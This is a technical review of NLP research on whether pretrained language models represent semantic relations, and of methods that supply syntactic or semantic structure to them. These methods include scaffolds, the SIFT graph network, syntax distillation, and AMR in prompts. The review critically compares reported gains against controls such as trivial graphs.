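A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent. Kim and colleagues' models had learned family relations that two of three probes missed almost completely. At the last layer, however, a linear map turns the hidden state into a score for each word, so if no linear probe can extract anything about a property there, the property cannot raise or lower any word's score on average. This doesn't follow for earlier layers, because the model can still process the information nonlinearly. Wu and colleagues' DM probe found most of the links, so it did not fail in this sense.

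A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered properties such as tense about equally well from models trained on tasks that required them and models trained on tasks that didn't. Control tasks can't show whether the model uses a property, because they only test whether the probe memorized its answers. Showing use requires an intervention that harms the model's performance more than an equally large random one does. Dependency labels in BERT pass this test when the more precise intervention methods are used.

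The inference from weak probing to weak performance has the least direct evidence for relations of meaning. Agarwal and colleagues found no reliable link between probing and performance for syntax, and the review found lower scores where syntax and meaning interact, but not lower rates of successful probing. Comparing many models' DM probing scores with their results on tests of who did what to whom would tell us more than either finding. Until someone does this, we can't treat a 25% shortfall on DM as a measure of how well a model grasps these relations, though it is a reason to test that.

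## The view that models should be given semantic structure, and how it is done

Wu and colleagues concluded from their probing result that if RoBERTa doesn't make relations of meaning easy to extract by itself, engineers should supply them during finetuning. In *Linguistic Frameworks Go Toe-to-Toe at Neuro-Symbolic Language Modeling*, Prange, Schneider and Kong (2022) call more broadly for "linguistic scaffolding of language models" with representations that capture relations beyond surface structure. They note that abstract relations are harder to probe than shallow syntax, and they expect a limit to what models can learn from raw text alone.

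The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Pretrained models surface relations of meaning poorly.
2. Language tasks depend on those relations.
3. A parser can find the relations in new text.
4. So a model that receives the parser's output, or learns from it, should do better on the tasks.

The first premise rests on the probing results, which have measurement problems. The second holds more for some tasks than for others. A reader has to work out who stopped whom to judge whether "The judge by the actor stopped the banker" means that the banker stopped the actor, but can often tell whether a film review is favourable from a word such as "dreadful". The third premise is fairly safe for English. The parser that Wu and colleagues used scored 92.5 F1 on DM in a 2019 competition, where about half of the test text came from outside its training domain.

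Even if all three hold, the conclusion follows only if finetuning on the task doesn't already bring out the relations the task requires. RoBERTa learned to parse DM almost as well as syntax when trained on labelled graphs, so it can compute these relations when training rewards them. Finetuning may reward them enough with 400,000 labelled examples but not with 400. If the argument is right, supplying semantic structure should help most where labelled examples are scarce.

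A parser also can't give a model any information about a sentence that the sentence doesn't already determine, as Pimentel and colleagues' argument about hidden states implies. It contributes what it learned from tens of thousands of annotated sentences. The methods differ mainly in how they pass this knowledge to the model.

### A second task during training

Before pretrained models, the usual way to use structure was a pipeline, in which a parser analysed each sentence and passed its output to a second system. Pipelines are slow because the parser has to run on every new sentence. The parser's mistakes also cause errors in the second system.

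Swayamdipta, Thomson and colleagues (2018), in *Syntactic Scaffolds for Semantic Structures*, avoided both problems by using syntax only in training. A scaffold is an extra task that shares most of the network with the main task. Training minimizes

Σ L₁(x, y) + δ Σ L₂(x, z)

The first sum covers sentences x with labels y for the main task, such as semantic roles. The second covers sentences with syntax trees z, which may come from a different collection. L₁ and L₂ are the losses on the two tasks, and δ sets the weight of the syntactic loss.

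The syntactic task is much simpler than parsing. For every stretch of words up to a maximum length, the network predicts whether it is a phrase and, if so, of what type. In "Mary gave the dog a bone", "the dog" is a noun phrase and "dog a" is not a phrase. The predictions are independent and don't have to form a tree. After training, the researchers discard the part of the network that makes them, so the finished system takes no more computation to run than one trained without syntax trees.

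This kind of scaffold should help with semantic roles because the participants in an event are usually phrases, so recognizing phrases is part of finding the participants. In the main dataset, 44% of participants were noun phrases and 13% were prepositional phrases.

| Task | Without scaffold | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| FrameNet roles | 67.0 | 69.1 |
| PropBank roles | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| Coreference | 67.2 | 67.8 |

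Swayamdipta and colleagues report a gain of 3.6 points on FrameNet over the best earlier system. Their baseline without syntax already beat that system by 1.5 points, so the scaffold accounts for the other 2.1. Part of the scaffold's gain may come from additional text, because FrameNet had only 3,139 training sentences and the syntax trees came from other sentences. For PropBank and coreference, the trees covered the same sentences as the main task, so those gains must come from the syntactic labels.

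Using three labels (noun or prepositional phrase, other phrase, and non-phrase) worked best, scoring 69.1 on FrameNet. The full set of phrase types scored 68.7, and separating only phrases from non-phrases scored 67.7.

These networks predate BERT and started from fixed word vectors. On the same PropBank test, adding ELMo's hidden states raised the score of another group's system from 82.1 to 85.5, about four times the scaffold's gain. Swayamdipta and colleagues thought the two improvements were compatible and suggested that semantic scaffolds might help applications with little labelled data. Wu and colleagues later tried a semantic scaffold on RoBERTa, alongside their own method.

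### A graph network on top of the model

Wu and colleagues call their method SIFT, for semantics-infused finetuning. An external parser produces a DM graph for the sentence, and RoBERTa computes a vector for each word. A graph network then updates each word's vector using the vectors of the words it is linked to in the DM graph. Finally, SIFT takes the largest value in each position across all the word vectors, appends RoBERTa's summary vector for the sentence, and passes the result to a classifier. Training on the task adjusts RoBERTa and the graph network together.

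The graph network is a relational graph convolutional network, or RGCN. Each of its layers computes

hᵢ′ = ReLU( W₀hᵢ + Σᵣ Σⱼ Wᵣhⱼ / nᵢᵣ )

Here hᵢ is the current vector of word i and hᵢ′ is the new one. The outer sum runs over the link types r, and the inner sum runs over the words j that have a link of type r to word i. The number of such words is nᵢᵣ. W₀ and Wᵣ are learned matrices, with a separate Wᵣ for each link type. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. SIFT also adds a reverse of every link, so information flows both ways.

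Take "Mary pushed John", with the vectors (1, 0) for "Mary", (0, 1) for "John" and (1, 1) for "pushed". Suppose that W₀ and the patient matrix leave vectors unchanged and that the agent matrix doubles them. The new vector for "pushed" is

(1, 1) + 2 × (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (3, 2)

For "John pushed Mary", it is

(1, 1) + 2 × (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (2, 3)

The verb's vector now encodes who pushed whom. A network that ignored the labels would apply the same matrix to both words and average the results. If that matrix left vectors unchanged, the result would be (1.5, 1.5) for both sentences. In practice, RoBERTa's vectors already differ between the sentences, so the graph network is not the only source of the distinction. "Mary" and "John" have no direct link, so information about one reaches the other only in the second of SIFT's two layers, through "pushed". For tasks with two sentences, SIFT lets the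 words of each graph attend to the words of the other and then adds two more layers.

The method adds between 3 and 118 million parameters to the 125 million of RoBERTa-base, and the finished model takes 1.4 to 1.8 times as long to run.

### What SIFT gains

Wu and colleagues tested SIFT on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding benchmarks. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA), whether a review is positive, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another (RTE and the much larger MNLI). The table compares SIFT with other ways of supplying structure to RoBERTa-base. The average covers all eight tasks and counts MNLI twice because it has two evaluation sets.

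| Method | What it adds to RoBERTa | CoLA | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RoBERTa | nothing | 63.1 | 79.0 | 86.4 |
| SIFT | DM graph with labels | 64.8 | 81.0 | 87.0 |
| Unlabelled graph network | DM graph without labels | 65.2 | 80.2 | 86.8 |
| SIFT-Light | DM graph in training only | 64.1 | 80.6 | 86.7 |
| Syntactic version of SIFT | syntax tree with labels | 63.5 | 80.9 | 86.7 |
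| Parser features | the parser's hidden states | 64.2 | 79.7 | 86.4 |
| Scaffold | DM parsing as a second task | 62.5 | 71.1 | 85.5 |

SIFT scored at least as high as RoBERTa on every task, but the average gain is only 0.6 points, and CoLA and RTE account for nearly two thirds of it. The RTE scores come from only 278 examples, so a 2-point gain means five or six more correct answers. Plain RoBERTa's RTE score had a standard deviation of 1.6 between runs. On MNLI, which has 392,000 training examples, and another task with 363,000, the gains were between 0.1 and 0.4.

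Wu and colleagues reported scores on GLUE's development sets because access to the official test sets is restricted. SIFT has more settings to tune than plain RoBERTa, so part of its gain could come from choosing settings that happened to suit the development examples.

Syntax trees helped about half as much as DM graphs. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that RoBERTa needs semantic structure more than syntactic structure, as the probing results would suggest. The evidence is thin, because the two versions tie on both MNLI evaluation sets to one decimal place, and half of their total difference comes from CoLA. CoLA tests grammatical acceptability, so it is an odd basis for a claim about meaning. Removing the labels from the DM graphs slightly improved the CoLA score and preserved about two thirds of the average gain.

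The semantic scaffold did worse than no structure, nearly all because of a 7.9-point drop on RTE. Its average on the other tasks was within about 0.1 of plain RoBERTa's. RTE is one of the smallest tasks, with 2,500 training examples, so the parsing task may have outweighed it during training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the scaffold slightly improved a paraphrase task of almost the same size.

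SIFT's average gain with RoBERTa-large was again 0.6, from a baseline of 88.7. Wu and colleagues infer that semantic information is little more accessible in the larger model than in the smaller one.

### Few examples, misleading overlap and lost knowledge

Experiments supported the prediction about scarce labels. Wu and colleagues finetuned RoBERTa-base and SIFT on random samples of MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

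| Training examples | RoBERTa | SIFT | RoBERTa, other domains | SIFT, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 392,000 | 87.7 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| 1,963 | 76.1 | 77.6 | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| 785 | 68.6 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 71.8 |
| 392 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 60.5 | 63.7 |

With 392 examples, SIFT scored higher than plain RoBERTa by 2.5 points on familiar domains and 3.2 on others. Doubling the examples to 785 would have raised plain RoBERTa's score by about 10 points. If the improvement is roughly even over that range, the DM graphs helped about as much as 100 more labelled sentence pairs. That could matter where labels are very expensive, but for most tasks it is a modest saving.

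The HANS test checks whether a model relies on shared words instead of structure. In each pair of sentences, the second uses only words from the first, and in half of the pairs it doesn't follow from the first. Models tend to answer that it does. The table gives accuracy on the pairs where it doesn't follow, for which guessing would score 50%.

| Type of overlap | First sentence | Second sentence | RoBERTa | SIFT |
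|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | The judge by the actor stopped the banker. | The banker stopped the actor. | 68.1 | 71.0 |
| Unbroken sequence | The judges heard the actors resigned. | The judges heard the actors. | 25.8 | 29.5 |
| Whole clause | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | 37.9 | 37.6 |

SIFT helped with the first two types, where the DM graphs of the two sentences should differ in who did what. It made no difference to the third, where the graph of "The actor slept" is typically part of the larger graph and the answer depends on the meaning of "if". The improvements fit the theory but are small compared with the remaining errors. The model has an explicit graph and still gets 70% of the "unbroken sequence" pairs wrong, so it is mostly not using the graph to answer.

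GLUE also has a set of 1,104 diagnostic examples sorted by the kind of knowledge they require. Scores are correlations, multiplied by 100.

| Kind of knowledge | RoBERTa | SIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Who did what to whom | 43.5 | 44.6 |
| Logic | 36.2 | 38.3 |
| Word meaning | 45.6 | 44.8 |
| World knowledge | 28.0 | 26.3 |

The loss on world knowledge, such as knowing that the Grand Canyon is in the United States, was larger than the gain on the relations that DM graphs record. DM graphs don't contain such facts, so there was little reason to expect them to help there. Wu and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa loses some of what it learned in pretraining when finetuning passes through a sparse graph.

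Probes also did poorly at recovering relations between word meanings, such as the one between "spaniel" and "dog". DM can't supply these relations, and trying to supply one kind of relation may weaken another.

### SIFT-Light

SIFT needs a parser whenever someone uses the model. SIFT-Light removes that requirement by training two classifiers on the same RoBERTa. One reads RoBERTa's output directly, and the other reads it through the graph network. Both learn the same task, and both of their losses update RoBERTa, with a weight of 0.8 on the direct classifier's loss and 0.2 on the graph classifier's. After training, SIFT-Light uses only the direct classifier, so it runs as fast as plain RoBERTa.

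It averaged 86.7, keeping about half of SIFT's gain. On the larger tasks, it scored about the same as plain RoBERTa or very slightly lower.

Like a scaffold, SIFT-Light discards its extra component after training, but it did better on average than the scaffold Wu and colleagues tried. A likely reason is that the scaffold trains RoBERTa to reproduce every DM link, whether or not it is useful for the task. In SIFT-Light, the graph influences RoBERTa only through its effect on the task answers.

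### Syntax in pretraining

Finetuning happens after most of a model's representations have formed. Several groups have instead added structure to the word-prediction objective, where it can shape the hidden states from the start of training. Most of this work uses syntax, because parsers can produce syntax trees for large amounts of text with little effort.

Kuncoro, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Structure Distillation Pretraining For Bidirectional Encoders*, had BERT learn from a teacher, a small language model that builds a syntax tree as it generates words. The teacher is good at grammar but slow to train, so it saw only 3.6 million sentences, about 3% of BERT's training text. BERT then learned to predict each hidden word partly from the text and partly from the teacher's guesses:

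loss = α × (loss against the teacher's probabilities) + (1 − α) × (loss against the true word)

With α set to 0.5, half of the target probability goes to the true word and the other half is spread over words to which the teacher assigns high probability.

A difficulty is that the teacher reads from left to right, while BERT also sees what follows. In "The dogs by the window [hidden] the cat", a teacher that has read only the first five words would favour plural verbs such as "bark" and "chase", but "bark the cat" is ungrammatical. So Kuncoro and colleagues trained a second teacher that reads from right to left, and combined the two:

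p(w) ∝ p(w | words before) × p(w | words after) / p(w)

Suppose the first teacher gives "bark" a probability of 0.30 and "chase" 0.10, while the second gives "bark" 0.01 and "chase" 0.20. If the two verbs are equally common, their combined scores are proportional to 0.003 and 0.020, so "chase" is almost seven times as likely as "bark".

| Test | Plain BERT | BERT with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-structure parsing | 95.35 | 95.70 |
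| Dependency parsing, with labels | 95.13 | 95.23 |
| Semantic roles | 86.08 | 86.39 |
| Coreference | 72.71 | 73.69 |
| Linear probe for supertags | 93.88 | 95.20 |
| CoLA | 53.1 | 55.3 |
| Seven other GLUE tasks | 84.2 | 83.5 |

A supertag is a detailed grammatical category that specifies what a word combines with. In a sentence about computer owners who "use their TV sets as screens", plain BERT's probe missed that "as screens" belongs with "use", while the new model's probe got it right. This probing test is the only one in the table without finetuning, and it has the largest reduction in errors, about 22%. The probe's selectivity also rose, so the probe wasn't simply memorizing words. The training objective can therefore affect how easily a probe recovers structure, but little of the advantage remains once finetuning has taught a model the same structure.

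The improvement seems to come from the teacher's tree structure. With a teacher trained on the same sentences but without tree structure, BERT mostly did worse than with no teacher. In preliminary tests, that teacher lowered BERT's coreference score from 72.5 to 69.3.

Adding syntax improved semantic role labeling, especially when there were few training examples. With 5% of the training data, the score rose from 79.9 to 80.6. But it lowered the average score on GLUE tasks other than CoLA. Kuncoro and colleagues suggest that the model captured grammar better but meaning less richly because its teacher was trained on so little text. Wu and colleagues cite this drop as a reason to leave pretraining unchanged and add structure for each task.

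A more direct method is to change which words a model attends to. *Sudden Drops in the Loss (2023)* describes a penalty for BERT-style training based on attention between syntactic neighbours, which are words linked by a dependency. For each pair, the researchers take the highest attention weight that any head assigns in each direction, add the two, and multiply the sum by a constant λ. A negative λ rewards attention between neighbours and a positive one discourages it, so they can train the same model with more or less syntactic attention.

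Other models generate the tree itself, as brackets among the words. The brackets make the text longer, which gives the model more computation per word and could help even if the tree were meaningless. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models (2025)* therefore compares real trees with trivial ones that always branch in the same direction. The trivial trees led to worse word prediction and much worse scores on tests of grammar.

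### Seven formats and one prediction task

Prange and colleagues compared syntax and meaning by measuring how much each helps a model predict the next word. They finetuned the pretrained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on about 26,000 *Wall Street Journal* sentences that annotators had analysed in several formats.

For each word to be predicted, they extracted the part of the sentence's graph around it: its parents, grandparents, siblings, children and a few other relatives. They removed anything attached only to later words. A small network used the vectors of the related earlier words and the labels of their links to score every word in the vocabulary, and they added these scores to GPT-2's own.

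The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the correct token. A model that always spread its probability equally over 46 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 46.

| Structure added to GPT-2 | Kind | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None, without finetuning | – | 59.3 |
| None, finetuned on the same text | – | 45.9 |
| Universal Dependencies | syntax, word to word | 32.7 |
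| DM | meaning, word to word | 31.4 |
| Prague dependencies | meaning, word to word | 30.7 |
| Phrase structure | syntax, with abstract nodes | 29.8 |
| Phrase structure with functions | syntax, with abstract nodes | 29.0 |
| Prague graphs | meaning, with abstract nodes | 26.8 |
| EDS | meaning, with abstract nodes | 24.7 |

All seven formats helped considerably. EDS, which derives from the same grammar as DM but has nodes for units larger than a word, saved about 0.9 bits per token. Semantic formats did better than syntactic ones of the same kind, but the choice between word-to-word links and abstract nodes mattered more overall. DM did better than the syntactic dependencies by only 1.3 and did worse than both versions of phrase structure. One reason, according to Prange and colleagues, is that a word-to-word link is useless until both words have appeared, whereas a phrase node can already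 give information about what is coming.

The improvements are so large because the graphs contain part of the answer. In "Numerous injuries were reported", for example, the model has to predict "reported" from the words before it. The EDS graph shows that the next word takes "injuries" as an argument, which rules out "the" and most other candidates. Human annotators drew that link after reading the whole sentence. Prange and colleagues acknowledge this and present the numbers as an upper bound. Their conclusion that GPT-2 lacks some of this structure doesn't follow from these numbers, because even a model with a perfect representation of the preceding words could not determine how an unseen word will attach to them.

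In a follow-up study, *Empirical Sufficiency Lower Bounds for Language Modeling with Locally-Bootstrapped Semantic Structures*, Prange and Chersoni (2023) first reduced each piece of graph to a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the next word has a parent or a child among the graph's nodes. The list left out the labels and the identities of the words involved. With correct facts, perplexity still fell from 46.1 to 33.9 for the Prague graphs and to 28.0 for EDS. Prange and Chersoni then had a small network predict these facts from GPT-2's hidden states, as a usable system would have to. The predictions were 84% correct for the Prague graphs and 90% for EDS, but the improvement over finetuned GPT-2 disappeared.

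Prange and Chersoni found this puzzling, because randomly flipping 20% of the correct facts made them less accurate than the predictions, yet the facts still helped. They concluded that the distribution of errors matters more than the error rate. They also observed that the predictions slightly hurt performance on easy words, which are the great majority.

A simpler explanation for much of the contrast is that a randomly corrupted graph still contains information about the next word that only an annotator could have had, while a predicted graph contains only what was already in GPT-2's hidden states. A predicted graph could still help by making that information easier to use, but it didn't in this experiment. SIFT has an advantage because its parser sees the complete sentence and has learned from annotated graphs. But the same limit applies, which may be one reason SIFT's gains are so much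 smaller than those from annotators' graphs.

### Translation into logic outside the model

The last approach leaves the language model's weights unchanged and does the reasoning in a separate solver. A program translates text into a meaning graph and then into logical statements, from which the solver derives the answer. The solver's steps are reliable and can be inspected, so errors can come only from the translation.

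Hite, Saud and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and ASP*, built such a system for logic puzzles. Answer set programming, or ASP, is a language for stating what a solution must look like, and a solver then finds every combination that fits. One of their puzzles describes five children waiting in line at a zoo, each with a favourite animal and a balloon, and asks who stood where. The system works in stages:

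- GPT-4o lists the categories and their members, such as the children's names and the balloon designs, and formats them as facts.
- It identifies which categories pair off one to one, and a short program turns these into rules. Each child, for example, has exactly one favourite animal.
- It breaks the clues into simple sentences with consistent wording.
- A separate parser turns each simple sentence into an AMR graph.
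- A hand-written program looks for known names and categories in the graph, checks whether the graph marks the statement as negative, and writes the corresponding constraint.

From "Naomi's favorite animal is not the tigers", the system produces

`:- favorite_animal_of("Naomi","tigers").`

which tells the solver to reject any solution in which Naomi's favourite animal is the tigers.

The system solved this puzzle and Einstein's Riddle, a well-known puzzle about five houses, but the first needed a manual correction. The AMR parser dropped the negation in "Johan is not last in line", so the resulting constraint put Johan last. Other clues put Mario first and a boy second, and Johan is the only other boy, so the puzzle would have had no solution. That kind of error is easy to notice, but in a puzzle with fewer clues, the solver might have returned a wrong answer with no sign of an error.

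Two puzzles are too few to estimate how often the system works, and Hite and colleagues did not compare it with a language model that writes the constraints itself. They cite a system that works that way and gets nearly perfect results, but they argue that their own is easier to inspect and guarantees valid syntax if its inputs are correct.

It is also unclear how much the meaning graph contributes, because GPT-4o rewrites the clues before the AMR parser processes them. One clue about the girl who likes tigers reads, "Her balloon did not have hearts or stripes." GPT-4o splits it into two sentences and replaces "her" with "the girl whose favorite animal is the tigers". The language model therefore resolves the pronoun before parsing, although early probing studies found pronoun reference to be one of the hardest relations to recover.

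## Whether supplied structure still helps once controls are applied

If the probing gap exists because pretraining represents semantic relations poorly, giving a model correct relations should help it more than giving it arbitrary ones. If the model already represents these relations in a form that probes miss, a correct graph may help no more than an arbitrary one. Wu and colleagues' comparison of RoBERTa with and without a DM graph can't distinguish these possibilities, because their method, SIFT, also adds layers and gives the classifier more of RoBERTa's output.

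### Graphs without linguistic content

In *An Empirical Revisiting of Linguistic Knowledge Fusion in Language Understanding Tasks*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) kept SIFT's architecture and changed only the links in its graphs, so that the graphs contained almost no linguistic information. Their sequential graph links each word to its neighbours in both directions, and their balanced tree groups the words evenly, regardless of grammar. They drew the link labels at random from the list of real relations.

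In "The judge by the actor stopped the banker", DM links "stopped" to its agent, "judge". The sequential graph links "stopped" to "actor" instead, with a random label. If SIFT relied on the graph to identify who stopped whom, the sequential graph should cause errors.

The researchers also tried a reduced DM graph with only the six most common relation types, which keeps 75 to 90% of the links. The table gives GLUE scores. The scores for CoLA (grammatical acceptability) and RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) are for RoBERTa-base, and the averages count each of the eight tasks once.

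| Graph | CoLA | RTE | Average, base | Average, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain RoBERTa) | 63.1 | 79.0 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| DM (SIFT) | 64.8 | 81.0 | 87.0 | 89.3 |
| DM, six relation types | 65.6 | 81.8 | 87.2 | 89.8 |
| Sequential | 65.5 | 81.3 | 87.2 | 89.7 |
| Syntax tree | 63.5 | 80.9 | 86.6 | 89.0 |
| Balanced tree | 65.3 | 81.1 | 87.1 | 89.5 |

The sequential graph did at least as well as DM, and the balanced tree did better than the real syntax tree, so the gains over plain RoBERTa don't depend on correct links or labels. However, the small lead of the trivial graphs is only weak evidence that they are better. The base scores for RoBERTa, SIFT and the syntax tree on CoLA and RTE match those Wu and colleagues had published, so Yu and colleagues probably reused those scores and ran only the new graphs.

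The researchers then looked for the source of the gains. Plain RoBERTa classifies a sentence from its summary vector alone, while SIFT also pools the word vectors. With the pooling kept and the graph network removed, RoBERTa-base scored 64.5 on CoLA and 80.4 on RTE, which is 1.4 of SIFT's 1.7-point gain on CoLA and 1.4 of its 2.0-point gain on RTE. Replacing the graph network with ordinary transformer layers of about the same size gave 64.8 and 81.2, matching SIFT on CoLA and slightly exceeding it on RTE. Most of the improvement on these two tasks seems to come from giving the classifier the word vectors, and the rest from extra layers.

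SIFT's advantage with few labelled examples had been the best support for supplying semantic structure, so Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 5 to 50% of the training data. On CoLA and RTE, the sequential graph matched or beat DM at every size, and the other tasks showed similar trends. An advantage with few labelled examples is therefore not evidence that the model needed the semantic relations.

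The comparison with trivial graphs covered only GLUE. On HANS, where models do poorly if they rely on shared words, SIFT's gains were largest when the two sentences differed in who did what to whom. A trivial graph should not help with those pairs, but nobody has reported testing one. DM may therefore still help a little on sentences designed to require it.

### Training a model to parse first

One can also train the model on annotated structure and then on the task, instead of attaching a graph. Glavaš and Vulić (2021) did this with syntax in *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?* They finetuned BERT and RoBERTa on an English treebank until the models parsed about as well as the best parsers of the time, then finetuned them on language-understanding tasks.

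Training on trees might overwrite useful knowledge from pretraining, so the researchers also made versions in which they froze the original weights during parsing and trained only small added layers, called adapters, on the trees.

| Model | Training on trees | HANS | MNLI | Social reasoning | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 53.3 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 92.4 |
| BERT | all weights | 56.7 | 84.4 | 58.8 | 91.9 |
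| BERT | adapters | 53.3 | 84.1 | 58.3 | 92.4 |
| RoBERTa | none | 67.4 | 88.4 | 67.2 | 94.7 |
| RoBERTa | all weights | 64.5 | 87.7 | 66.5 | 94.9 |
| RoBERTa | adapters | 66.3 | 87.9 | 67.3 | 94.7 |

The only clear gain is BERT's 3.4 points on HANS, where syntax matters most. RoBERTa lost 2.9 points on the same test. Glavaš and Vulić suggest that RoBERTa had already learned this syntax from its larger pretraining corpus, which would explain why it didn't improve but not why it got worse.

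Gains were larger in transfer between languages. The researchers trained multilingual BERT on Turkish syntax trees, finetuned it for causal reasoning in English, and tested it in Turkish. Its score rose from 52.0 to 57.4. As a control, they trained the model to predict hidden words in the same Turkish sentences, without the trees. This raised the score to 56.4, so about four fifths of the gain came without any syntactic annotation. In three similar cases with French and Chinese, the share ranged from about half to nearly all. Most of the benefit seems to have come from reading more text in the language.

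Glavaš and Vulić also compared the models' hidden states before and after each kind of training. Training on parsing changed BERT's upper layers about as much as finetuning on MNLI did, but in a different way. BERT had evidently learned something new from the parse trees, but not what MNLI required. So a model can lack some of the structure that linguists annotate and still not benefit from being given it.

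### Correct trees and predicted trees

Poor parses could also hide a real benefit of supplying syntax. *Do Syntax Trees Help Pre-trained Transformers Extract Information?* (Sachan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared human-annotated trees with automatic ones. The researchers added a graph network for syntax trees to BERT, either on top of the model or inside its attention layers, and tested the combined model on semantic role labelling.

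Human-annotated trees raised F1 on newspaper text from 87.5 to 90.1 with the network on top and to 91.0 with the network inside. Automatic trees gave marginal gains or none, even when the parser had been trained on annotated text of the same kind. Even the human-annotated trees didn't help on named entities.

Sachan and colleagues conclude that BERT already contains most of the information an automatically parsed tree could provide. Parser errors may also have cancelled out a benefit. But the gain with human-annotated trees overstates what perfect parsing could achieve, because the participants the model has to find are phrases in those same trees, so a correct tree shows where each participant can begin and end. Prange and colleagues' graphs, which made it easier for GPT-2 to predict the next word, had a similar problem.

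### AMR in the prompt

Large language models can receive structure as text, without a graph network. Most of this work uses AMR, which writes out a sentence's concepts and relations in nested brackets. "The dog bit the child" becomes:

```
(b / bite-01
   :ARG0 (d / dog)
   :ARG1 (c / child))
```

Here b, d and c name the nodes, and each slash introduces a node's concept. The number in "bite-01" marks a sense of the verb. For this verb, ARG0 is the one that bites and ARG1 is the one bitten. The notation leaves out articles and tense.

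Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and some older models each input sentence with its AMR, without further training. The tasks included detecting paraphrases, translating from English to German and turning questions into database queries. The table shows GPT-4's results. An example counts as helped or hurt if the AMR improved or worsened the answer.

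| Task | Text only | Change with AMR | Helped | Hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 78.3 | −3.0 | 16.5% | 20.2% |
| Translation | 27.5 | −0.8 | 16.5% | 21.2% |
| Logical fallacies | 55.6 | −0.5 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Biomedical events | 39.7 | −3.9 | 4.8% | 11.7% |
| Database queries | 43.8 | +0.6 | 4.9% | 4.3% |

The overall changes are small, but many individual answers changed. On paraphrases, the AMR affected more than a third of answers, so GPT-4 wasn't ignoring it. One could supply the AMR only for examples that would benefit, but Jin and colleagues found it hard to predict which ones would.

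Idioms were one source of errors, because AMR abstracts from grammar but often keeps an idiom's literal words. "Her swan song disappointed her fans" means that her final performance disappointed them, but its AMR contains a song modified by "swan". That graph looks more like the one for "Her bird song disappointed her fans" than the one for the correct paraphrase.

Jin and colleagues also explain why a good representation may not suit a model that is already trained. "388 + 12" is easier to add than "three hundred eighty-eight plus twelve", and a system trained on digits could use a simpler procedure. AMR could offer the same advantage to a system trained on it. But a model with fixed weights works best with the representations its pretraining prepared it to use, which are mostly ordinary text. GPT-4 tended to make errors when going from the AMR to an answer, so the researchers expected more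 from models that could handle this step than from better parsers.

### Asking for semantic analysis without supplying it

In *Rethinking Semantic Parsing for Large Language Models*, An, Si and colleagues (2024) told models to use semantic parsing to understand the sentence, without supplying a parse. Across seven GLUE tasks, this hint raised the average score from 75.4 to 77.3 for GPT-3.5, from 79.4 to 81.3 for GPT-4o mini, and from 79.3 to 80.3 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

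With GPT-3.5, they also compared the hint with actual parses. Putting a parse in the prompt lowered the average score by 2.9 points and the MNLI score by 11.3. Asking the model to write a parse itself lowered the average by 1.0 point.

The scores don't show that the hint leads to any semantic analysis, though one interpretation is that models analyse sentences better in their own way than through a written parse. An and colleagues compared the hint with the instruction to think step by step, which lowered the average by 0.4, but not with a plain request to read the sentence carefully, which might have worked just as well as the hint.

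### Long dialogues

*Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?* (Raut, Zhu and Pacheco, 2025) reports the clearest gain from including AMR in a prompt. Raut and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini with text, with text and AMR, and with AMR alone. For dialogue summaries, they used vectors from a separate model to measure how similar each model's summary was to a human one. With no example summaries in the prompt, adding AMR to the text raised Llama's similarity from 66% to 76%. They take this as strong evidence that AMR helps models draw information from long texts.

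Their other results suggest a simpler explanation, that AMR mostly helped Llama produce the expected kind of summary. After brief finetuning on dialogue summaries, Llama reached 75% from text alone and 76% with AMR, so most of the original gain disappeared once it had learned what kind of summary to write. The researchers also cut off every answer at the first line break, which could lower the score of a model that opens with a remark such as "Here is a summary". If the AMR prompts made such openings less common, the score would rise even if Llama understood the dialogue no better.

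Phi-3 showed a similar pattern on SNLI, an inference test with the same three possible answers as MNLI. Without examples, it scored 27% on text alone and 39% with AMR, while guessing would score about 33%. With five examples, it scored 82% on text alone, and adding AMR no longer helped. Since five examples raised the text-only score so much, the low scores without them were probably due to trouble with the answer format.

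Elsewhere, AMR usually made no difference or hurt performance. On questions about short passages, it lowered Llama's score from 59% to 52% when the prompt contained three examples. It didn't help on questions that require combining two documents, although these prompts were also long. Nor did it help Mistral or Phi-3 on the dialogues.

### A reported gain of 12 points from finetuning

If the difficulty is that models have seldom seen AMR, training on it should help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported large gains from doing so in *SR-LLM*. They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on ten tasks together, with up to 10,000 examples of each. Half the examples had only text, and half also had a structure. They ran the experiment separately with AMR, phrase-structure trees and logical formulas, and averaged the results.

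On paraphrases, the finetuned model scored 81.0 with a structure in the prompt and 68.7 without one. A model finetuned only on text scored 68.9. The gain on SNLI was larger, from 35.5 for the text-only model to 54.9 with structures. Of the three formats, AMR helped most. A 70-billion-parameter Llama also improved on all five of the tasks it was tested on.

Zhang and colleagues used one random seed, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs. GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the one they finetuned, produced most of the structures. When GPT-4o writes a graph for an ambiguous sentence, its interpretation becomes part of the input, which may help a weaker model in ways that an ordinary parser wouldn't. They also tried a dedicated AMR parser in prompts and got nearly the same results, but they didn't try it in finetuning.

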